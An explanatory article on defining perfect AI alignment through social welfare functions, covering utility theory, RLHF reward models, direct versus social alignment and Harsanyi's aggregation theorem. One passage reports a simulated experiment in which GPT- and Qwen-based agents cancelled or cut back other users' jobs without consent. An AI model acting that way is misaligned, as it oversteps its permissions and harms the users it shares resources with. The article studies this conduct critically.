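# Defining perfect AI alignment by the aggregate preferences of a population

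## Preferences, utility and the question of whose goals an AI serves

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions, preferences and norms. Much of the research concerns methods for training systems, testing them and correcting them when they go wrong. Applying these methods requires a standard, but researchers do not agree on what a perfectly aligned system would be.

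One answer draws on welfare economics, which judges policies by their effects on people's well-being. Each member of a chosen population has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number showing how much that person prefers it. A measure of social welfare combines these functions. On this view, a system is perfectly aligned if it always chooses whatever scores highest on that measure. Korinek and Balwit (2022) set out a version of this standard, which they call "ideal social alignment", in *Aligned with Whom?*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. The underlying idea is widespread. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists four theses about preferences and rationality and finds that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. One thesis is that a system serving a single person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can. Another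 is that a system serving several people should do the same for their aggregate preferences.

Both theses assume that preferences can be measured, and the second also assumes that they can be combined. Economists and philosophers have worked out fairly precisely when these assumptions are justified.

### From preferences to numbers

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations. Her preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she also likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. Preferences with both properties form an ordering, which means that all the options can be ranked from worst to best, with ties allowed.

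Real people do not always meet these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the case of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. She has no ranking of the two, which is different from being indifferent between them. The money pump is a well-known argument for transitivity. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she regards as an improvement. If she starts with A, a dealer can sell her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument works only if she continues to value each swap at some positive sum however much she has already paid, so it does not prove that intransitive preferences are irrational. Most formal work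 still assumes transitivity.

A utility function can represent the traveller's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. The function gives a higher number to whichever option she prefers. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, it could assign Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3, or equally 1, 2 and 900. Such a function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters.

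Ordinal utilities can't be meaningfully averaged, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the problem with two coin tosses. One leads to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other to outcomes numbered 0 and 5, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but gives the second toss the higher average, 5 against 3.

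To get numbers that can bear averaging, one has to learn how far apart the options lie. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the distances with lotteries. Offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets

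(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4.

The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the new function is four times the old one plus one. Stretching or shifting the scale in this way, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. A utility function with this property is cardinal because the relative sizes of its differences have meaning. The construction assumes that the traveller judges a lottery by its expected utility, the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that she can be represented as doing so if her preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy certain further conditions.

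Even cardinal utility measures each person only on her own scale. A second traveller who ranks the cities in the same way and becomes indifferent at the same 3/4 has the same utility function as the first. Yet one of them may love Cardiff while the other merely finds it the least bad option, and none of their choices between cities or lotteries would reveal the difference. Judging that one person's gain is larger than another's loss (an interpersonal comparison) therefore requires information or assumptions beyond those choices.

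### One score for many people

A social welfare function takes everybody's utilities and returns a single score for each option open to society. The option with the highest score is, by definition, the one society prefers. Korinek and Balwit describe it as a generalisation of the individual utility function and note that it appeals to AI developers because they already train systems to maximise a number. The choice of function determines how much a gain to one person counts against a loss to another.

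The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes, used the term in a second sense, for any method that turns individual orderings into a collective ordering. Arrow held that interpersonal comparisons of utility have no meaning, so his functions take only rankings as input. A function that adds up or otherwise weighs utilities across people needs more information than rankings provide.

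### How developers turn choices into a score

Companies that build language models do not ask anyone for a utility function. They commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe in three stages. First, paid annotators read a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the one they prefer. Second, the developers use a large set of these picks to fit a reward model, a function r that gives a number to any response to any prompt, including responses no annotator has seen. Third, they adjust the language model itself. Its behaviour amounts to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible response, and training changes the policy so as to raise

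expected reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Limiting this distance keeps the model from drifting too far from its earlier version. The limit weakens as β grows, so with a large β even a small gap in reward between two responses can shift a lot of probability from one to the other.

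Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, it sets the probability that an annotator picks y at

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

The predicted probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each option has a probability of 50 per cent. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a probability of about 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. Training then adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

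The formula gives each response a single reward, which is the same for everybody. As Halpern and colleagues observe, this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement. A response might win 73 per cent of its comparisons with a rival because every annotator leans slightly towards it and picks it 73 times in 100, or because 73 per cent of annotators always pick it and the other 27 per cent always reject it. If the data don't record who made each choice, these two populations look the same, and the fitted gap in reward is about 1 in both. The reward model therefore doesn't show that, in the second population, the same minority loses every time.

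Fitting a reward model to people's preferences does little harm when they mostly agree, and the method has worked well on tasks of that kind. When people disagree, fitting the model becomes a way of settling a dispute rather than estimating something. It is also a little unclear whose dispute is being settled. The annotators are a small group, and the developers must hope that their choices represent those of a wider public, which the training procedure does not identify.

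### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit use the economics of delegation to examine whose goals count. When a principal delegates a task to an agent, the principal may misjudge what she wants, she may fail to convey it, or the agent may fail to turn it into the right actions. This leaves open whether the principal is society or the operator, the person or firm that builds and runs the system. They call it direct alignment when the system pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to others, and social alignment when it pursues society's goals, taking account of the welfare of everybody it affects.

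They illustrate the difference with two invented cases. In the first, Ted builds a tool for screening job applicants and removes race from the training data to prevent racial bias. But the past decisions in the data reflect existing bias, and the tool learns to discriminate using names, addresses and schools, which correlate with race. This is a failure of direct alignment because the tool does what Ted tried to prevent.

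Mark builds a recommendation system for a social network and sets it to maximise engagement. Engagement and political polarisation both rise, and Mark changes nothing when he learns of the polarisation. The system did what its operator wanted, but it failed at social alignment.

Mark's case has real counterparts, though the evidence on polarisation is less settled than the story suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that systems trained to maximise clicks learn to make users more predictable, rather than just learning what they like. He suggests only that this may be contributing to polarisation and extremism.

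Korinek and Balwit also give a variant in which Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, though the code and the consequences are the same as before. They class this variant as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark set a goal narrower than the one he really had. So to tell whether a system is directly aligned, one has to know what its operator wanted as well as what the system does and what effects it has. The two kinds of failure can also coincide, as when Ted's tool both frustrates Ted and harms the applicants it wrongly turns away.

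The economist's idea of an externality separates the two standards. Korinek and Balwit apply the term whenever an AI system affects people without their consent and without compensation from whoever benefits. Examples include surveillance that intrudes on privacy and unfair discrimination against applicants for jobs or loans. Some externalities work through prices, as when automation lowers the demand for labour and so reduces the wages of people who never dealt with the system. Externalities can also be beneficial. A tool for scientific discovery, for example, may be worth far more to the public than its developer earns from it.

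An operator who cares only about its own returns will ignore all of these harms. Social alignment requires the system to take them into account, but not to eliminate them. A system that displaces some workers but creates a great deal of value may still be worth having, depending on how society would weigh the two.

### Who "we" are

Standard definitions of alignment often pass over this distinction. The clearest example of a direct definition is from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 counted a system as aligned with its operator when it tries to do what that operator wants. A system could meet this definition even if its operator wants something harmful to everyone else. Because the definition concerns what the system is trying to do, a well-meaning system that makes mistakes can also qualify. But Christiano has used broader language too. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a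 podcast on AI safety, he began with an AI that tries to do what "you" want, moved within a few sentences to what "we" want, and gave as his example of misalignment a system at cross purposes with humanity. What "you" want and what "we" want are much the same when a person asks an assistant to book a train, but they differ in the case of Mark's recommender.

Yudkowsky (2004) took the opposite starting point in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposing that a very powerful AI should carry out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown further together. The "we" is explicitly the whole species, but the AI would follow an idealised version of people's wishes rather than their current preferences.

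In a 2019 book, Russell described the problem as one of giving machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". Korinek and Balwit fairly object that "our" could mean all of humanity or some part of it, and this short definition does not settle which. Russell does address the question elsewhere. His slides for a talk that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published include one headed "One robot, many humans", on how to weigh different people's preferences. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines human objectives as preferences among lotteries over complete futures, which applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework to everything a person might care about. It lists as an open research problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. Russell also told the magazine Noema, for *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knows in the field expects to install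 a single universal set of human values.

Korinek and Balwit set out to fill roughly this gap. Their benchmark replaces the operator with society, so anyone who uses it must state which people make up that society and how to combine their preferences.

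## The definition: choosing what scores highest for the whole population

Written out, the definition needs a population of n people, a set Π of policies that the system could follow, a utility function for each person and a social welfare function W. Let uᵢ(π) be the utility that person i can expect if the system follows policy π. The system is perfectly aligned with the population if it follows a policy π* in Π such that

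W(u₁(π*), …, uₙ(π*)) ≥ W(u₁(π), …, uₙ(π)) for every π in Π.

That is, no available policy scores higher than the one it follows. Suppose a system books appointments for three patients at a clinic and can follow any of three policies, which give the patients these utilities:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
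| Late | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

If W adds up the utilities, the system is perfectly aligned when it follows Early. If W is the utility of the worst-off patient, it is perfectly aligned when it follows Mixed. No sensible W selects Late, because all three patients prefer Mixed. The formula doesn't determine whether the system should follow Early or Mixed until somebody chooses W.

### What each part leaves open

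Choosing W partly means choosing weights. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) maximise a weighted sum of utilities and cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to support that form, but the weights remain open.

The formula above applies W to each person's expected utility, but one could instead apply W to the utilities people end up with and then take the expectation. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when a generative AI tool should query its user, measures welfare in this second way. The two methods give the same answer when W is a sum, but they can differ for other welfare functions. Suppose W is the lowest utility, and a system tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets an indivisible good worth 1. Each person's expected utility is 1/2, so the first method gives the toss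 a score of 1/2. But one of them always ends up with 0, so the second method gives it 0, the same score as giving the good to the same person every time.

The formula also fixes n in advance, which is a problem for policies that change how many people exist. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI powerful enough to redistribute consumption freely and control the size of the population. If it maximised total utility, it would create the largest possible population of people with lives barely worth living. If it maximised average utility, it would keep the population small, by means that could range from birth control to killing. With a fixed population, total utility is n times the average, so the two objectives select the same policies. A developer could choose either and see no difference until the system could influence population size.

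A best policy may not exist. In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, the probability that a system picks one option over another depends on the difference in their scores, through the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. Welfare is highest when the system always picks the option with the larger weighted sum of utilities, but the curve never reaches a probability of exactly 1. Scaling up the system's parameters brings the probability as close to 1 as one likes, so Wojtowicz and colleagues optimise over a set that includes both the policies a system can reach and their limits. The share of welfare lost by stopping short of the limit is at most 2e^(−νm), where ν is the scale and m is the smallest nonzero gap in weighted utility among the choices the system will face. With m = 0.5 and ν = 10, the loss is below 1.4 per cent. Whether a system can reach the limit is a technicality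 when the gaps are large, but the scale needed for a given accuracy grows without bound as the population approaches indifference between two options.

### Ideal social alignment

For their benchmark, Korinek and Balwit assume that society has complete and well-defined preferences over every choice relevant to the system, and that society itself creates, operates and fully controls the system.

A welfare function always supplies complete preferences, because any two scores can be compared. Korinek and Balwit offer welfare functions as a way of weighing benefits and costs, but their assumption requires only a ranking of the options. Their ideal is so far a little more general than the formula, because a society might rank its options by convention without anyone measuring utility. They acknowledge that completeness is a strong assumption, and give Arrow's theorem on combining preferences as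 one reason why real societies will generally not satisfy it.

Giving society control of the system would remove the gap between the operator and everybody else. In the social network story, Mark could leave his recommender running because the polarisation harmed other people. If society were the operator, those people would be part of the principal, and their losses would already count in the goal given to the system. Only people left out of the definition of society could still suffer an externality.

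Under the two assumptions, social alignment reduces to direct alignment. Delegation can still go wrong for a society in the same ways as for a single operator. For example, a public agency with a clear mandate against racial bias could still build Ted's biased screening tool. The two assumptions therefore guarantee a system that satisfies the formula only if direct alignment also succeeds. Both assumptions are needed. A company that controlled the system could ignore even the clearest social preferences, and a society with no ranking of the options would have nothing definite to ask for, even if it controlled the system.

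Korinek and Balwit also describe a route without social control, in which a "true altruist" operates the system and uses it to implement society's preferences. They describe perfect altruism as giving another person's welfare exactly as much consideration as one's own. This is close to maximising an unweighted sum of people's welfare, but a society that gives priority to its worst-off members would rank some options differently. An operator who is perfectly altruistic in this sense could therefore fail to do what society prefers.

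Korinek and Balwit emphasise that the supposed altruist becomes a dictator whenever her view of society's preferences differs from the real ones, or those preferences change. They consider this a significant risk where no democratic process can correct her. It can happen even if she starts with the right ranking and her motives stay the same. While her ranking is right, her system and one that society controls could follow the same policy and earn the same score. If society's preferences later change, it can redirect the system it controls, but it has to persuade the altruist to redirect hers.

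Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a more dangerous version of the problem involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. They assume that AGI could dominate humanity, and argue that if it were aligned with its operators, it would pursue their goals even when those were thoughtless or malicious. The operators could take power covertly or manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. They think it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power. Even the altruist can make mistakes, and the better her system carries out her wishes, the less protection everyone else has from them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude that alignment is undesirable, since they think misaligned AGI could also be catastrophic, but they regard good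 governance as essential.

### Definitions that compare rankings

Some other definitions compare the AI's own preferences with human ones. Worley (2018), in *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"*, introduced a formal statement that he had reached through several attempts. He treats humanity as if it were a single agent with a utility function U_H, and writes U_A for the AI's. Requiring the two functions to be identical would be too strict, because an AI may need preferences on matters to which humanity is indifferent. Requiring the AI to value every option at least as highly as humanity does would mean comparing numbers on two unrelated scales. His first proposed condition therefore concerns only order. The AI is aligned with humanity over a set of options X if, for all x and y in X,

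U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

An AI that is indifferent between everything, so that U_A gives every option 0, counts as aligned with humanity because the right-hand side becomes 0 ≤ 0, which is always true. For the same reason, it also counts as aligned with people who want the exact opposite of what humanity wants. The contrapositive is that if the AI strictly prefers x to y, then humanity does too. This rules out preferences that humanity doesn't share, but it doesn't require the AI to have any of the preferences that humanity does have.

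The condition is also too strict in one respect. If humanity is indifferent between x and y, the left-hand side holds in both directions, so the AI must be indifferent as well. Worley's stated intention was to leave the AI free in such cases. Replacing both signs with strict ones fixes both faults:

U_H(x) < U_H(y) implies U_A(x) < U_A(y).

An indifferent AI now fails as soon as humanity prefers anything to anything else, and an AI may break humanity's ties as it likes.

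The repaired condition still covers only the options in X. Suppose the traveller values Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 3/4 and Cardiff at 1, while an AI travel agent ranks the cities in the same order but values Bangkok at only 1/4. If they could have either Bangkok for certain or an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff, which is worth 1/2 to both, she would choose Bangkok and the AI would choose the gamble. To rule out this disagreement, X has to include lotteries as well as cities.

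Comparing whole rankings catches errors that checking a single maximum misses. Suppose society ranks four options A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a system ranks them A, D, C, B. With all four available, the system picks A and satisfies the formula. If A becomes unavailable, it picks D, the worst option. A system that meets the repaired condition would pick one of society's best available options from any subset of X. This seems much closer to what people want from perfect alignment when a system will face circumstances nobody has foreseen. The formula gives the same result only if it must hold for every feasible set the system might face.

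Worley then dropped utility functions because he doubted that humanity's preferences are consistent enough to form one. His final version also requires people to know enough about the AI to believe it shares their values. He left open how to construct humanity's values from those of individuals, which he described as a neglected area of research.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, used a looser idea of alignment: the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. If an agent's only desire is to see another agent's desires satisfied, the two are "maximally aligned". Askell and colleagues acknowledged that this account was vague. The questions they left open included which agents an AI should be aligned with, how to combine different people's rankings, and what exactly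 "overlap" means.

Overlap is harder to define precisely than it looks. One natural measure is the share of pairs that both agents rank the same way. If society ranks four options A, B, C, D, then a system that ranks them B, A, C, D and a system that ranks them A, B, D, C each agree with society on five of the six pairs. But when all four options are available, the first system wrongly chooses B, while the second correctly chooses A. Counting pairs doesn't account for which options are available or how far apart the misordered options lie, and the damage from a misordered pair depends on both.

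*Total alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2016) requires more than ranking outcomes correctly. A totally aligned agent can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome, so it also knows how much better one outcome is than another and doesn't need rough safeguards such as an instruction to keep its impact low. Yudkowsky uses "value" as a stand-in for whatever we really do want or should want. The definition therefore specifies how accurate a perfect system must be, but not whose preferences it must be accurate about or how to combine them.

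### What counts as the best available policy

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) specify every part of the formula. They fix a prompt with m possible responses and represent the population as a probability distribution over lists of m utilities, one for each response and each between 0 and 1. A response's score is its average utility over users drawn from this distribution. The feasible policies are those within a fixed Kullback-Leibler distance of the pre-trained model. They compare actual training methods with the best feasible policy and call the shortfall distortion.

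Their standard is more modest than the word "perfect" suggests, since they call high average utility a minimal requirement. Putting everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1 assumes that they can be meaningfully compared between people. The population also consists of users, so if one of them asks for a convincing lie to tell a neighbour, her satisfaction counts, but the neighbour's loss does not unless the population and its utilities include it. A policy could therefore be optimal by this standard and still fail at social alignment.

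The limit on distance can greatly lower the utility of the optimal policy. Suppose a pre-trained model gives a response with average utility 0.2 nine times in ten, and one with average utility 0.8 the rest of the time. Always giving the better response would yield 0.8, but this is feasible only if the permitted distance is at least about 2.3. If the permitted distance is about 0.51, the better response can have a probability of at most 1/2, and the best feasible policy yields 0.5. That policy is optimal by definition, although it gives the worse response half the time.

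What the system knows about its users also affects which policies are feasible. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, distinguish a lottery, which gives every user the same probabilities of each response, from a policy that can vary those probabilities with information about the user. They give an example with two responses and two equally common types of user. One type has utilities (1, 0) for the two responses and the other has (0, 1). A lottery that gives the first response with probability q yields q for one type and 1 − q for the other, so the average is

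(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1/2,

whatever q is. A policy that knows each user's type can give everyone their favourite, and the average is 1. An average of 1/2 is thus perfect among fixed lotteries and only half of what is possible once the system can tell users apart.

Every fixed lottery has the same average, so the average also gives no reason to prefer an even lottery to one that always serves the same type. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers, alongside the average, an objective called uplift, which requires every type of user to do better with the algorithm than on their own. If each type could score 0.4 on their own, the even lottery would achieve uplift, but always serving one type would not. If each could score 0.6, no fixed lottery would achieve uplift, though all would still have the highest possible average.

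How much personalisation helps depends on how well the system can tell what each user wants. Suppose a signal identifies a user's type correctly with probability p, and the system serves the response that the signal indicates. Each type then gets its favourite with probability p, so the average is p. A signal that is right three times in four gives 0.75, and one that is no better than a coin flip gives 1/2 again. Brodkey and colleagues show more generally that when what the system observes is unrelated to what people want, averaging any personalised policy over the observations gives a fixed lottery with the same welfare.

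Even perfect information about each person doesn't help when everyone must share the same outcome. Suppose the two responses were instead two possible routes for a bus line, with the same utilities as before. Even with information about everyone's type, the planning system could choose only one route, and the best average would be 1/2. Much the same is true when one person's gain rules out another's, as when a system decides which patient receives a kidney, one of the cases that Wojtowicz and colleagues study. Such decisions need a rule for settling disagreements, however much information the system has about each person.

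Giving everybody their own AI agent does not avoid this problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate agents with a single shared one in four simulated settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted jobs run overnight on a shared budget that was too small for all of them. One agent serving everybody, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, achieved 64 per cent of the highest possible value. Separate agents for each researcher achieved 30 per cent when they could exchange messages and 7 per cent when they could not.

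Not all of that gap comes from conflicting preferences. As teams grew, more agents did nothing. In teams of sixteen, only 10 per cent of agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 ever acted. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value made teams of four and eight outperform the single shared agent. So separate agents can serve a group well, at least in small teams, but here they did so once one of them ranked everybody's jobs on a common scale, which is the role of W in the formula.

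### Goals, choices and outcomes

The formula scores policies, so the definition seems to base alignment on a system's choices. People also call a system aligned because of its goals or its results, and a system can be aligned by one of these standards but not by another.

Suppose a system that distributes vaccines among towns tries to do what the population would want, but sends one town too few doses because its population figures are wrong. The system can still be aligned by Christiano's definition, which concerns only what a system is trying to do. Askell and colleagues likewise note that a maximally aligned agent can fail because it has a mistaken belief or can't carry out what it intends. Korinek and Balwit recognise that some definitions judge an agent by what it is trying to do, but hold that what ultimately matters to the principal is what the agent does.

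Another system's goal is to maximise its owner's fees, which happen to be highest where the need is greatest. Its choices are exactly right until the fees change. Korinek and Balwit treat goals and actions as two descriptions of the same thing, because fully specified goals determine actions in a given environment and one can infer the goals from the actions. The vaccine case suggests that this inference is weaker than they imply. As long as fees follow need, serving the owner and serving the public produce the same deliveries, so nobody could tell from the deliveries which goal the system has.

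Outcomes also depend on luck. If the system has the right goal and accurate figures but a freak flood destroys a shipment it sent, the result is bad, but the choice was still the best one available. The formula allows for this because it uses each person's expected utility.

Whether the system with the faulty figures counts as misaligned depends on the feasible set, Π. If Π contains only policies that rely on the information the system has, the one it followed may well be the best. If Π includes policies based on correct figures, the same deliveries fall short of the best policy. When someone uses the definition to assess a real system, ignorance and incompetence therefore count as misalignment if the feasible set is broad, and a poor system can count as perfectly aligned if the set is narrow.

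Good results can also come from conduct that people would object to. In the shared-budget experiment, agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Paliskara and colleagues regard the interference as undesirable, but their score measures only the value of completed work. A defender of the formula can reply that if users mind having their jobs cancelled, their utility functions should include this, but that works only if the utilities cover how the system acts as well as what it gets done.

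## How individual utilities are combined into one score

In the clinic example, the perfectly aligned booking system followed Early under one welfare function and Mixed under another, so anyone who applies the definition needs a reason to choose one function over the others. The four most common candidates differ in how much they penalize inequality and in how much one must know about people's utilities for the scores to be meaningful.

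### Four welfare functions

The utilitarian function, which economists also call Benthamite after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, adds up everybody's utility:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

Korinek and Balwit mention a special case in which each person's utility rises in proportion to her consumption. The sum is then total consumption, and maximising it means maximising economic efficiency regardless of who gets what.

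A weighted sum multiplies each utility by a number wᵢ that fixes how much person i counts:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

The maximin function, also called the Rawlsian function after the philosopher John Rawls, is the utility of the worst-off person, min(u₁, …, uₙ). The Nash function, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, which makes sense only if all the utilities are positive.

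Halpern and colleagues compare two language model responses, which we call Broad and Divisive. Broad is worth 2 to every annotator. Divisive is worth 3 to half of them, represented here by Rosa, and 1 to the other half, represented by Karl. The weighted sum in the table gives Rosa a weight of 0.4 and Karl 0.6.

| Response | Rosa | Karl | Sum | Weighted sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
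| Broad | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| Divisive | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 3 |

Divisive and Broad tie under the plain sum, and Broad scores higher under the other three functions. Suppose Rosa's utility from Divisive could rise above 3 while Karl's stayed at 1. Divisive would then score higher under the plain sum as soon as Rosa's utility passed 3, under the weighted sum once it passed 3.5, and under the product once it passed 4. Broad would always score higher under maximin, which uses only the lowest utility, because Karl's would still be 1.

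These functions belong to one family. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a formula for combining people's consumption that works equally well for positive utilities:

(u₁^μ + u₂^μ + … + uₙ^μ)^(1/μ).

When μ = 1, this function is the sum of the utilities, and as μ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility. For a fixed population, its ranking approaches that of the Nash product as μ approaches 0. At μ = −1, Broad scores 1 and Divisive scores x/(x + 1), where x is Rosa's utility. Divisive's score stays below 1 however large x is, so a function can take everybody's utility into account and still always rank Broad above Divisive.

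A technical flaw in maximin is that it can let the system choose a response even when another is better for somebody and worse for nobody. If a third response were worth 5 to Rosa and 2 to Karl, it would tie with Broad at 2, so the system could choose Broad, although the third response is better for Rosa and no worse for Karl. Economists would say that the third response Pareto-dominates Broad. The usual fix is to break ties by looking at the next worst-off person.

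### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

In 1955 Harsanyi gave an argument for the weighted sum that doesn't assume at the start that utilities should be added. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed, finite population facing lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes. In its simplest form it has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over the lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
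2. Society's preferences over the same lotteries obey them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Premise 3 alone allows some weights to be zero or negative. Greaves uses a stronger version, which makes every weight positive by also requiring society to prefer one lottery to another if somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference.

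The example with Rosa and Karl shows how the premises work. Suppose there is also a mirror image of Divisive, worth 1 to Rosa and 3 to Karl, and a coin decides between the two. Each person now expects

(1/2 × 3) + (1/2 × 1) = 2,

which is what Broad would give for certain. Both are indifferent between the coin toss and Broad, so by premise 3 society is too. By premise 2, society's utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for Divisive and for the mirror image. If society treats Rosa and Karl alike, those two utilities are equal, and so the toss is worth exactly as much to society as Divisive. Broad and Divisive must therefore tie, just as they do under the sum.

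The general proof works the same way. Premise 3 implies that society's utility for a lottery depends only on the list of everybody's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes their lists and, by premise 2, society's utilities in the same proportions. Only weighted sums plus a constant turn every mixture of inputs into the same mixture of outputs.

A supporter of the Nash product has to reject premise 2 or premise 3, depending on when she multiplies. If she multiplies expected utilities, the coin toss scores 2 × 2 = 4 although both of its possible results score 3, which violates premise 2. If she multiplies final utilities and then averages the products, the toss scores 3 and Broad scores 4, which violates premise 3 because everyone is indifferent between them. Maximin has the same problem.

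Some critics would give up a premise. Greaves cites the economist Peter Diamond, who questioned premise 2 in 1967. If a hospital has one kidney and two equally needy patients, a coin toss seems fairer than giving the kidney to one of them outright. But a society that obeys the expected-utility axioms and is indifferent about which patient gets the kidney must also be indifferent to the toss. People who value equality for its own sake object to premise 3. Suppose one coin toss leaves Rosa and Karl with either 3 each or 1 each, and another results in either Divisive or its mirror image. Each person expects 2 from either toss, so premise 3 makes society indifferent between them, even though only the first guarantees that Rosa and Karl end up equal.

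Alignment researchers still often rely on the theorem. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, technical arguments for aggregating preferences usually start by requiring the AI system itself to obey the expected-utility axioms, which makes premise 2 a design decision. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when a decision-maker violates a condition like premise 3 only slightly, the resulting rule is still close to a weighted sum.

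The theorem does not determine the weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) makes them equal by adding an impartiality condition, which requires society's ranking to stay the same when people swap utility levels. Harsanyi also reached equal weights by imagining an observer who must choose for society with an equal chance of being any of its members. An observer who maximises expected utility will rank options by average utility, and will therefore be indifferent between a certain 2 from Broad and an even chance of 3 or 1 from Divisive. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but argued that people in that position would follow maximin, which selects Broad.

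### Whether the utilities measure welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. His theorem adds up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, the numbers that describe people's choices between lotteries, and these may not measure the well-being that Bentham wanted to add up. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* traces the objection to the claim that such utilities are really ordinal. The lottery method gives Bangkok a utility of 3/4 for the traveller because the average utilities of lotteries then match her choices. One could describe the same choices by squaring all her utilities and replacing the average with a different formula, so her choices don't show which set of numbers measures how well off she is.

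Adding up well-being can rank options differently from adding up utility. Suppose each person's well-being is the square of her utility, so that she is cautious about gambling with her well-being. Broad then gives Rosa and Karl a well-being of 4 each, 8 in total, while Divisive gives them 9 and 1, or 10 in total. Bentham would choose Divisive, but Harsanyi's sum still gives a tie. Harsanyi's sum adds the square roots of well-being, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. Philosophers call such views prioritarian.

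Greaves defends Harsanyi, calling the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to any one numerical scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but nothing in their usage settled whether the gap between two lives was twice the gap between two others. On her account, Harsanyi proposed a precise meaning for a vague word and then showed that utilitarianism is true under that meaning, rather than confusing utility with some other well-defined quantity.

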